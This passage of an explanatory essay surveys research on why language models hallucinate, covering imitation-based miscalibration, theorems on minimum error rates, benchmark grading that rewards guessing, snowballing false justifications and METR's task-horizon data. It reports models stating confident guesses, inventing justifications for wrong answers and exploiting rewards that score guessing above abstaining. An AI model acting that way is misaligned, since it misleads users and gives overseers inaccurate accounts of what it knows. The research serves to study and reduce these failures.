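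TruthfulQA tested models that are now at least five years old. Popular misconceptions also account for only some hallucinations. They cannot explain a wrong answer about Adam Kalai's birthday, for example, because there is no popular misconception about it.

### Guessing what the expert knew

Leo Gao described the mechanism that does apply to the birthday, in the 2021 forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Behaviour cloning means training a system to make the recorded actions of human experts as probable as possible. In Gao's view, prompting GPT-3 to act like an agent is the same thing on a larger scale. It goes wrong when the expert has information that the system lacks. If *h* is that hidden information and *x* is what the expert does, then

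*P*(*x*) = Σₕ *P*(*x* | *h*) *P*(*h*)

In the birthday example, *h* is the true date and *x* is the sentence that an expert who knew the date would write. Generating a sentence from *P*(*x*) is mathematically equivalent to drawing a date from the model's prior and then writing as if one had looked it up. Gao stresses that nothing in the output shows that the model drew the date at random.

The hidden advantage can also be a skill. An expert who is good at mental arithmetic will rarely use a calculator, and a model that copies the expert will use one just as rarely, however bad it is at arithmetic. A model that knows more than the expert will ask for information it doesn't need and then ignore it. Because an imitator expresses doubt where the expert would, a more capable one is not automatically better calibrated. Gao expected the problem to persist even in superhuman models. He saw reinforcement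 learning as a partial solution, because an overconfident or underconfident system earns less reward, but he warned that developers find it hard to write a reward that a model cannot exploit.

Once a model's guess is in the text, it can lead to further errors. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a game in which a prize is hidden in one of two boxes. The training data come from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on these records, without seeing the prize's location, correctly gives each box a 50% chance of being the expert's choice. But if the model itself then picks box 1, it predicts with certainty that the prize is there, because the prize was in box 1 every time the expert opened it. The real chance is still 50%. The paper calls this a self-delusion, because the model treats its own choice as evidence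 of where the prize is.

The same reasoning applies to a made-up birthday. Before DeepSeek-V3 writes anything, 15 June should have a probability of about 0.3%. Once it has written "15 June", it is continuing the kind of text that people mostly write when they know the date. If a user then asks for Kalai's star sign, the model will probably answer "Gemini" confidently, although without other evidence that answer has about a one in twelve chance of being right. This explains drift better than LeCun's formula does. A single bad guess is enough to produce the biography with a false Harvard doctorate, since everything after the guess can be soundly inferred from it.

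Ortega and colleagues' solution is for the model to treat its own output as an action it took. Let θ be the location of the prize and *a* the chosen box. Ordinary conditioning multiplies the prior *P*(θ) by *P*(*a* | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would choose *a*. If the model made the choice without knowing θ, that factor is irrelevant and should be dropped:

*P*(θ | do(*a*)) = *P*(θ) = ½

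The notation do(*a*) marks an intervention from outside the system that produced the data. By contrast, if the model opens the box and sees a frog, the frog is an observation and counts as evidence. A next-token predictor does not distinguish interventions from observations by default, but Ortega and colleagues show that training with the right error signals can teach it to.

The delusion does not arise when the model has all the information the expert had. If the prompt contains a biography that states Kalai's birthday, a person answering from it would copy the date, so a good imitator should copy it too. Imitation therefore poorly explains answers that contradict a document the user supplied. Those answers need another explanation, such as a failure to find or use the relevant passage.

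### Training on answers that the model does not know

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to post-training in a 2023 lecture. As The Decoder reports it, he described a pretrained model as holding a graph of facts, which fine-tuning (further training on example answers) teaches it to turn into replies. If the model has already learned that *Star Wars* is science fiction, an example that asks for the film's genre teaches it to state what it knows. If another example asks for the title of the film about Han Solo, and the model didn't learn that title in pretraining, the correct answer, *Solo*, teaches it to guess.

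Goldberg (2023) argues in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a model trained on an answer it doesn't know may just memorise it, which does no harm. But developers want the model to generalise from its examples, and from this one it can learn to answer without knowledge. In the example above, 40 of the 100 expert answers would be of this kind. The people who write the answers can't leave those 40 out, because they don't know which facts a given model has learned. Training a small model on a larger one's answers has the same problem, and can also teach the small model to abstain on questions it could have answered.

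Schulman and Goldberg both recommend reinforcement learning. Goldberg suggests a high score for a correct answer, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. If the scores were 10, 2 and −10, answering would score better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right was above 60%. But a reward can't encourage a model to say "I don't know" unless it already does so occasionally, so developers would first need some examples of abstention. Schulman thought that language models could already estimate whether they knew the answer to a simple question. He was less satisfied with the rewards then in use at OpenAI, which ranked two answers without showing how much better one was, and which depended on what human raters found convincing. Rewarding a model for sounding right could easily make it overconfident.

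Readers of Goldberg's post raised good objections. One pointed out that in OpenAI's own InstructGPT experiments, models fine-tuned on examples hallucinated less than both base models and models further trained with reinforcement learning. Another replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning was small and appeared only in the largest model, but that doesn't explain the improvement over base models. A third noted that fine-tuning usually adjusts the whole network, so it may teach the missing fact along with the habit of answering. Schulman's argument establishes an incentive to guess, but measuring its strength requires experiments.

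### Whether predicting many speakers requires inferring the truth

A more general objection is that imitation and knowledge are not easy to separate. When thousands of people describe the same event, the best way to predict what they all say is to work out what happened.

Take a claim that is equally likely to be true or false, and suppose that each source reports correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. Three sources have said that the claim is true. The posterior is

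0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) ≈ 98.5%

The best estimate of the chance that a fourth source will also say "true" is 0.985 × 0.8 + 0.015 × 0.2, or about 79%. A predictor that ignored what the sources had in common would give 50%. To reach 79% reliably, a predictor must do something equivalent to computing the 98.5% probability that the claim is true, so the objection is right that predicting speakers well involves estimating what is true.

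However, this predictor outputs 79%, the chance that one more person will say "true". If it answered "true" with that probability, it would deny the claim 21% of the time, though the evidence leaves only a 1.5% chance that the claim is false. Always choosing the most likely answer would solve the problem here, because most of the sources are right. But it would make the problem worse for questions like those in TruthfulQA if most people who write about the subject share the misconception.

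Bengio's flat-Earth example illustrates the same point. He told 80,000 Hours that, however many people said the Earth was flat, a good explanation of the data would be that they form a group with a false belief. An ordinary language model might well infer this too, but it would still predict flat-Earth claims on a flat-Earth forum, because that is what people write there. Wiblin, the interviewer, summarises the position similarly, saying that language models may represent truths internally but answer as some persona would.

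The pressure to infer the truth also varies with the fact. Knowing the shape of the Earth helps a model predict an enormous number of texts, while knowing a particular computer scientist's birthday helps with a handful at most. The objection is therefore weakest for isolated facts of the kind DeepSeek-V3 got wrong.

The objection threatens Bengio's remedy more than his diagnosis. If ordinary pretraining already produces estimates of what is true, developers might be able to extract them with a little further training, without reformatting the data and retraining from scratch. Bengio and colleagues rely on the same mechanism as the objection. They assume that training will favor one fact that explains many people's statements over a separate explanation for each, because the single fact compresses the data better, and they say this still needs to be tested experimentally. If the assumption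 is correct, it should also hold to some degree for ordinary language models.

The new data format would then mainly provide a way to ask for the estimate, since users could query "X is true" separately from "someone wrote X", as Bengio proposed in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a November 2025 talk. But nobody observes whether most claims are true, so in the trained network "X is true" might come to mean something like "a well-informed person would say X", which would often explain the data about as well. This is a case of the problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge they have solved only in part. When someone at the talk asked what was likely to be hardest, Bengio named this drift in meaning, which he could not completely rule out. He suggested checking for it by comparing the meanings with those of an ordinary language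 model.

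## Proofs that training statistics alone produce some hallucination

LeCun and Bengio both blame a choice that developers made, either the architecture or the training goal. A few theorists have asked how much hallucination would remain if the training text contained no false statements and the network were arbitrarily large and flexible. A model that closely matches such a text will still state falsehoods about one kind of fact, at a minimum rate that the theorists can calculate.

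### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) assume an idealised, unchanging world in which every training document is true and contains at most one fact. The model generates more documents of the same sort without a prompt. Kalai and Vempala consider only arbitrary facts, which a model that has not read them cannot infer from any rule or pattern. Their example is a post about what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday, and where. They leave out facts such as 572 < 120523, because a model can learn the rule behind them.

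The first step is to estimate the missing mass, which is the probability that the next document will state a fact that none of the *n* training documents contains. Nobody can observe it directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate it by dividing the number of facts that appear exactly once by *n*. This works because a document removed at random from the collection can stand in for the next one, and its fact is new to the other *n* − 1 documents only if that fact appears exactly once in the collection. So if 200 of 1,000 posts give a birthday that no other post mentions, about 20% of future posts will give a birthday that none of the 1,000 mentions.

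The 200 birthdays that appear only once in the training data matter here only because they indicate how common unseen birthdays are. The model may reproduce all 200 correctly, and its errors concern birthdays absent from its training data.

The second step uses distribution calibration. A model has this property if, for every *z*, the statements it generates with probability *z* also have an average probability of *z* in the training distribution. About 20% of such a model's output must be birthdays absent from its training text, because they make up about 20% of the language it is matching. The training text gives no information about which unseen birthdays are true, and each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that 20% is false.

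Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

Miscalibration runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the model is from distribution calibration. The third term is tiny when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, as they do for statements about lunches. Birthdays have only 364 falsehoods for each fact, which is not enough, and the theorem discussed below handles them better. The last term shrinks as the training set grows. The bound assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, though Kalai and Vempala prove versions with looser assumptions.

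They also show that nobody could prove a much higher floor in general. They describe an algorithm that repeats known facts most of the time and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than the share of facts seen once. A program that only repeats its training documents never states a falsehood, but it gives no probability to the unseen 20% of the language. Its miscalibration is therefore at least 20%, and the floor disappears.

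The minimum rate of hallucination depends on the kind of fact. If half of all posts about lunches report something that no other post does, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. Most references to published articles, however, appear many times, in other papers, on authors' CVs and in indexes. Kalai and Vempala therefore conclude that statistics do not force a model to invent references, although models were notorious for it. They suspect causes such as limited capacity, and think a different architecture or learning algorithm might help. They also find no clear statistical reason for a model to contradict a document the user supplied, since a program could compare the output with the document and discard any mismatch. LeCun's diagnosis could still be right about both invented references and contradicted documents.

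The proof does not depend on token-by-token generation, so it does not support the view that generating text this way causes hallucination. By the chain rule, training a model to predict tokens has the same objective as training it to match whole documents. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that writing one token at a time may hurt transformers for computational reasons, but that would be an additional source of error. An energy-based model fitted to the same text by maximum likelihood would have the same minimum hallucination rate.

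### Generating is at least as hard as classifying

The 2024 theorem has no prompts and no way to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues add both in their 2025 paper, and derive the earlier result from a more general one. Their idea is that a model able to generate only valid texts must in effect be able to tell valid texts from invalid ones. If it cannot do the second task, it will fail at the first. The theorem uses these quantities:

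- *V* is the set of valid texts and *E* the set of errors. Together they make up all plausible texts, and |*V*| and |*E*| are their sizes.
- *p* is the training distribution, which contains no errors, and *p̂* is the base model's distribution.
- *G* is the rate of invalid outputs, which is the total probability that *p̂* gives to texts in *E*.
- *M* is the error rate of a valid-or-invalid classifier. Half of its test cases come from *p* and half are errors picked at random from *E*. It calls a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|.
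- δ is a calibration gap. Add up the probability that the model gives to all texts above the threshold, do the same for the training distribution, and take the difference between the totals.

The theorem is

*G* ≥ 2*M* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. One is calling an error valid, which happens when the model gives that error a probability above 1/|*E*|. The error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test cases, so each such mistake adds at least twice as much to *G* as to *M*.

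The classifier also makes a mistake when it calls a valid text invalid, which happens when the model gives that text a probability of 1/|*E*| or less. Let *b* be the total probability of all such texts in the training distribution. Half of the test cases come from that distribution, so these mistakes add *b*/2 to *M*. By the definition of δ, the model must give the texts at or below the threshold a total probability of at least *b* − δ. At most |*V*| of these texts are valid, and each gets at most 1/|*E*|, so together the valid ones get at most |*V*|/|*E*|. The rest, at least *b* − δ − |*V*|/|*E*|, must go to errors. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

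The bound is useful only if δ is usually small, and pretraining pushes δ toward zero. Suppose the texts above the threshold have a total probability of 70% under the model and 60% in the training distribution. Scaling all their probabilities down slightly would reduce the average of −log *p̂*(*x*), which pretraining minimises. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of that average under such rescaling. The slope is zero where the average is at a minimum, provided that the network is flexible enough to make the adjustment. A δ of zero is a weaker condition than full distribution calibration, because it compares totals at a single threshold.

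The theorem has the same form with prompts, except that |*V*| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt and |*E*| becomes the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt.

### The birthday worked through

Take one person whose birthday is missing from the training text, and suppose that people who write about it always give the right date. There is one valid answer and there are 364 errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is right about all the false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes up half of the test cases, so *M* = ½. No date is above the threshold, so δ = 0. The theorem gives

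*G* ≥ 2 × ½ − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 99.7%

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%. If someone asked it three times, as Kalai and colleagues did with DeepSeek-V3, all three dates would be wrong 99% of the time.

For a large set of people, some famous and some obscure, the floor is again close to the share of facts seen once. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with 99% probability, any algorithm trained on *N* question-and-answer pairs satisfies

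*G* ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by *N*. They summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, base models should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. But with 10,000 pairs, the third term is about 90 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this example. With 100 million, the term falls to about 1.5 points and the floor is about 18%.

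Models learn from their training data how often to abstain. If people answer a certain kind of question about a person 90% of the time and otherwise say that they don't know, a model that matches them will do the same. When asked about someone it has no record of, it will therefore abstain 10% of the time and guess the other 90%. Kalai and colleagues use this model to show that their floor is nearly the best possible. The example also quantifies Gao's point that an imitator expresses doubt as often as the expert did, however little the imitator knows.

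Their framework also covers weak architectures. If no model of a given type can separate valid texts from errors, *M* is large for a reason unrelated to missing facts. Their example is the trigram model, an older language model that predicts each word from the two before it. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". In both cases the previous two words are "out of", so the model gets at least half of such sentences wrong. LeCun could argue that today's models fail in a similar way on questions that require planning. The theorem would then convert the failure into a rate of invalid outputs, but someone would first have to show that the architecture causes it.

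The proofs are less informative about real text because they assume that facts are independent and that the training questions resemble the ones users ask. Kalai and colleagues expect false training data and unfamiliar questions to raise the error rate. But Kalai and Vempala concede that some features of real text could lower the minimum rate, for example if models learn more reliably from documents that contain several related facts.

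### Honest probabilities and false sentences

The model that gives every date a probability of 1/365 has distribution calibration. In the training distribution, one of the 365 possible statements has probability 1 and the rest have 0, so their average probability is also 1/365.

The same model fails on answer calibration if it samples a date and states it as fact, because the sentence sounds certain but will be right only 0.3% of the time. A sentence that included the probability would be calibrated but would sound odd, as in Kalai and colleagues' example, "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

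The two kinds of calibration can conflict. Suppose the training text always gives a date, but the model answers "I don't know" about everyone it has no record of. A user would want this behaviour, but the model puts all its probability on a reply that never occurs in the training distribution, so δ is 1, the largest possible value, and the theorem no longer sets a minimum error rate. A model can therefore avoid the theorem's bound by abstaining, but it then no longer matches the training text, which is why Kalai and colleagues call hallucinations inevitable only for base models. A program that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database, used a calculator for sums and abstained on everything else would never hallucinate.

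The theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is about distribution calibration, while Bengio's remedy, a system with calibrated beliefs, requires answer calibration. His proposed predictor would give 15 June a probability of about 0.3% instead of asserting it, and about one in 365 claims given that probability would be true. Neither proof rules out such a predictor, though the paper's title can sound like a refutation of Bengio.

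The theorems fit Bengio's diagnosis quite well. They trace the errors to the goal of matching text, and Kalai and Vempala would expect even a superintelligent model to hallucinate if its goal were predictive accuracy. But the theorems do not show that Bengio's training method would produce good posteriors, and his system would face the same shortage of information. If it were tested on equal numbers of true and false birthdays it had never seen, its yes-or-no answers would be no better than chance. It would have the advantage of being able to give a probability instead.

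### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

If the floor applies only to base models, post-training should be able to remove it. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models work against this. The 2026 version of their paper in *Nature* is titled *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, according to a Georgia Tech notice.

Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability *q* of being right, answering earns *q* points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever *q* is above zero. A blind guess earns an average of 1/365 of a point on an unknown birthday and a quarter of a point on a multiple-choice question with four options. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore score higher on average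 than an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including the science test GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its rubric might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a hallucination. They think adding a few specialised hallucination tests would not help much as long as the main leaderboards reward guessing.

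They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *q* of being right can then expect

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying by 1 − *t* turns this into *q*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *q*)*t*, which simplifies to *q* − *t*. Answering is therefore better than abstaining exactly when *q* is greater than *t*.

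For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.) If a model is 80% sure, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. Guessing an unknown birthday would lose almost 3 points on average.

The effect on rankings can be large. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions. One abstains on the remaining 40, and the other guesses at random, getting 10 right and 30 wrong.

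| Grading | Score of the model that abstains | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 60 | 70 |
| *t* = 0.5, penalty 1 | 60 | 40 |
| *t* = 0.75, penalty 3 | 60 | −20 |
| *t* = 0.9, penalty 9 | 60 | −200 |

Several national exams have already penalized wrong answers, and Goldberg's reward for training models is equivalent to a confidence threshold of 60%. The proposal adds two things: it tells the model the threshold, and it builds the threshold into mainstream benchmarks. If the penalty is hidden, its size determines whether a model scores better by answering or abstaining when unsure, so developers will argue about which penalty is fair. Stating the threshold in the instructions avoids this because one model can adapt to every threshold and score best at all of them.

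The incentive applies to any system that takes the test, whether or not it generates answers token by token. This includes a system that searches the web and finds nothing, or one that plans its answers with a world model. Abstaining does not help either, because the grading penalises it. The algebra is correct, but it does not show how strongly developers train their models toward these scores, or how much of today's hallucination would disappear if the scoring changed. Only experiments that reward abstention can measure that.

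### Proofs that every model must fail somewhere

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use computability theory to reach a much broader conclusion. They treat a language model as a computable function from questions to answers, and the truth as a function *f* that gives each question exactly one correct answer. They define a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, it disagrees with *f* on at least one question.

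The proof uses Cantor's diagonalisation method. It lists all the models in a class, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and all possible questions. It then defines the truth so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on, which makes every model wrong at least once. To make every model wrong infinitely often, the proof instead makes the correct answer to question *k* differ from the answers of all the first *k* models. Model 5 then fails on question 5 and every question after it.

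The argument does not depend on a model's architecture, training data or prompting, so it is not limited to models that generate text token by token. It would also apply to LeCun's proposed systems if they learned only from question-answer pairs. Xu and colleagues exempt models that consult a database or a search engine, because such models have another source of information about *f*.

The result is weak because the truth is defined only after the models are fixed, specifically to contradict them. A pocket calculator "hallucinates" in this sense, because one can define a world in which 3 + 8 is not 11. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but any model that answers even one question outside its training data will be wrong in some formal world. The same is true of the calculator, and we can infer very little from it about whether a model must get real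 people's birthdays wrong. In OpenAI's summary of their paper, Kalai and colleagues call it a misconception that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. They do think that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have no available answer.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, restate the diagonal argument and add one based on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop running. Turing proved that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. If a model made only finitely many mistakes, a finite table of corrections would turn it into such an algorithm, so it must make infinitely many. This limit involves a real question rather than one whose answers were invented for the proof, and it holds for every architecture. But the proof allows the model only two answers,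 yes and no. A program could avoid all errors by running the code for a minute, then answering "yes" if it had stopped and "I don't know" otherwise.

The most direct reply to Xu's argument is that infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. Suppose someone picks a positive whole number so that 1 has probability ½, 2 has ¼, 3 has ⅛ and so on. Infinitely many numbers are greater than 20, but their total probability is about one in a million. Suzuki, He and colleagues prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) that the same can hold for a language model's errors. They accept Xu's negative theorem and strengthen it by constructing a single set of correct answers on which every possible model makes infinitely many errors. They also show that, whatever the correct answers are, a suitable algorithm with enough good training data can make the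 probability of an error arbitrarily small.

Suzuki and colleagues' algorithm, the Rote Memorizer, stores every training question with its answer. For any other question, it returns an empty string, which counts as an error. As the training data grow, unseen questions become rare and so do errors. The proof assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training questions and that every training answer is acceptable. With an alphabet of 27 characters and questions of up to 20 characters, the guarantee requires more than 10³⁰ examples. Suzuki and colleagues do not recommend the method. They use it to argue that where hallucination is a practical problem, the cause must be the data or the algorithm rather than diagonalisation.

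This fits with Kalai and Vempala's result, because the Rote Memorizer fails on exactly the questions missing from its training data, and the share of questions seen exactly once in training estimates how common those are. Both results imply that errors about arbitrary facts fade as coverage improves. They may fade very slowly, since Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a roughly constant share of items appears exactly once however large the collection becomes. The Rote Memorizer also shows why abstention matters. Its hallucination rate would be zero from the start if an empty string counted as "I don't know" instead of as an error.

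### The trade-off between hallucination and breadth

A model that only repeats its training text is safe but not very useful, and another group of theorems concerns models that go beyond it. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) and *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) study systems that are given examples of valid texts and have to produce new ones. Kalai and colleagues summarise the two papers as establishing a conflict between consistency (avoiding invalid outputs) and breadth (being able to produce the full range of valid ones). For broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training examples will either produce invalid outputs or leave out part of what is valid, which is known as mode collapse.

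A simple puzzle shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose a system has seen the numbers 2, 4 and 8 and has to produce more numbers of the same kind. The rule might be "even numbers" or "powers of two". The system can safely produce 16, which fits both rules. Producing 6 would be an error if the rule is "powers of two", but a system that produces only powers of two would miss most of the valid numbers if the rule is "even numbers". A few more examples would probably settle this case, but the theorems cover much larger families of possible rules.

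Kalai and colleagues say the result applies to any model that generalises, so token-by-token generation is not the cause. Abstention avoids invalid outputs, but a system that abstains in doubtful cases also leaves out the valid outputs among them. This matters little to someone who asks for a birthday, because one correct date or an admission of ignorance is enough. A chemist who wants every workable route to a new compound would lose much more, since a system that proposed only the routes most likely to work might leave out the best one.

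## Experiments on error growth and internal world models

LeCun's two claims are about how errors spread through an answer and what a network has learned about the world, which the proofs about training statistics do not cover. Researchers test error growth by giving models increasingly long tasks and recording when they fail. World models are harder to test because a system can give right answers for the wrong reasons.

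LeCun's formula, (1 − *e*)ⁿ, predicts that success falls as tasks get longer. He also makes the stronger claim that the problem is not fixable. Evidence that success falls much more slowly in newer models of the same type, or that checking repairs the errors, would count against that claim.

Most of these experiments count failed tasks rather than false statements. A model that writes a program that doesn't run has failed the task, but it makes a false statement only if it also reports that the program works.

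### Snowballing from a wrong first word

An early experiment did look at false statements. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. Each question in the first set asked whether a number was prime, and it always was. Those in the second asked whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and none had. Each question in the third listed 12 flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was always impossible.

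The researchers chose the prime and flight questions because a transformer probably cannot answer hard cases in a single step of computation. Yet more than 95% of the time, both models opened with "yes" or "no" before any reasoning. ChatGPT got 40% of the answers right and GPT-4 got 17%.

After a wrong first word, the models made up a justification for it. GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime and claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677, though the product is 9685. Zhang and colleagues then asked about the justification alone in a new conversation, for example whether 13 divides 9677. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims and ChatGPT 67%. The researchers call these claims snowballed hallucinations. In the examples they print, the right answer to the checking question is always "no", so a general tendency to answer "no" may account for some of the 87%.

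Missing knowledge cannot explain most of these false claims, because the models could reject them when asked separately. LeCun is right here that a token already written can cause later errors. But his formula assumes the same small risk at every token, and in this experiment most of the risk was in the first word. The result looks more like the self-delusion Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model treats its own guess as if an informed writer had made it.

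Zhang and colleagues also added "Let's think step by step" to the questions. The models then answered every senator question correctly and got at most 10% of the prime questions and 30% of the flight questions wrong. They were still generating one token at a time, but the answer now came after the reasoning. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining failures still contained a snowballed claim.

### Models that continue their own mistakes

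Snowballing needs only one bad token, so it doesn't show the effect of length alone. To isolate that effect, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that requires no outside knowledge or planning. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with an integer from −99 to 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

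All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant 1% risk per turn, that chance would have stayed above 50% for 68 turns. Accuracy measured separately for each turn also fell as the task went on, so LeCun's assumption of a constant risk was too optimistic in this case.

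Accuracy could have fallen because the text grew longer or because it contained errors. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with correct ones, or with a chosen share of wrong ones, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still nearly perfect. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and larger models were no less prone to it.

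They suggest it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation. If a text is full of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation. This explanation fits Bengio's view at least as well as LeCun's, since it attributes what happens after an error to imitation.

Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. The software also deletes their earlier reasoning from the text, so they start reasoning afresh each turn, which may have helped. Deleting the history helped ordinary models too, but telling them to check their answers helped only partly. All of these remedies keep autoregressive generation.

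Sinha and colleagues then tested how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, no model managed more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the risk of error were the same for every addition, GPT-5 would make about one error in 9,750 additions and Gemini one in 540.

The task is artificial, and doing well on it does not guarantee doing well on real work. But Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents, including web shopping and general research questions. They regard it as a property of current models, not of transformers in general, and think training might remove it.

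### How failure grows in METR's tasks

The largest body of data on task length and success comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts a 50% chance of success. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

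Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

This is LeCun's formula with minutes instead of tokens, and *h* is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Under the formula, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet that is 19 minutes, reasonably close to METR's 15. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many necessary subtasks and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

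The fit was only approximate. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), puts the models' 80% horizons at a quarter to a sixth of their 50% horizons, whereas a constant failure rate predicts about a third. Human success also fell more slowly as tasks got longer than a constant failure rate predicts. About half of the human attempts succeeded at 1.5 hours, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but more than 20% succeeded at that length.

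In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A new statistical analysis had fitted curves of the form

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/λ)ᵏ)

where λ sets the time scale. The risk is constant if *k* = 1, falls during the task if *k* is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. Ord concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, which is the opposite of self-conditioning.

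Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of this kind cannot establish that conclusion, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose that at every length, half of the tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half 1,000 minutes. An agent then completes 47% of 100-minute tasks and 44% of 200-minute tasks. If all tasks shared one constant failure rate, its success rate would fall from 47% to 22%. The risk of failure therefore seems to decline even though it is constant within every task. Ord had himself raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

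Zhao solves this problem by comparing repeated runs with longer tasks. If an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at a one-hour task, it has a 64% chance of succeeding in both of two separate runs. If the risk of failure stays constant, it also has a 64% chance of succeeding at a two-hour task of the same kind. That chance is higher if the risk falls during the task and lower if it rises. The comparison still works when tasks differ in difficulty, as long as the mix of difficulties is the same at every length.

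Zhao found no evidence of a falling risk for any model in METR's public records of tens of thousands of runs. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the risk appeared to rise. In the newer release it appeared to rise for nine of the ten strongest, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. Even a clear rise could mean either that errors build up during a task or that longer tasks are harder per minute of human work. Telling these apart requires testing the same task at several lengths, as Sinha did with additions.

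METR's repeated runs also show that random slips are only part of the problem. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every task carried the same constant risk per minute, GPT-5 should have succeeded in all six runs on fewer than 7% of these tasks. Success therefore depends a great deal on the particular task, which a formula based on length alone leaves out.

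### How fast the horizon has grown

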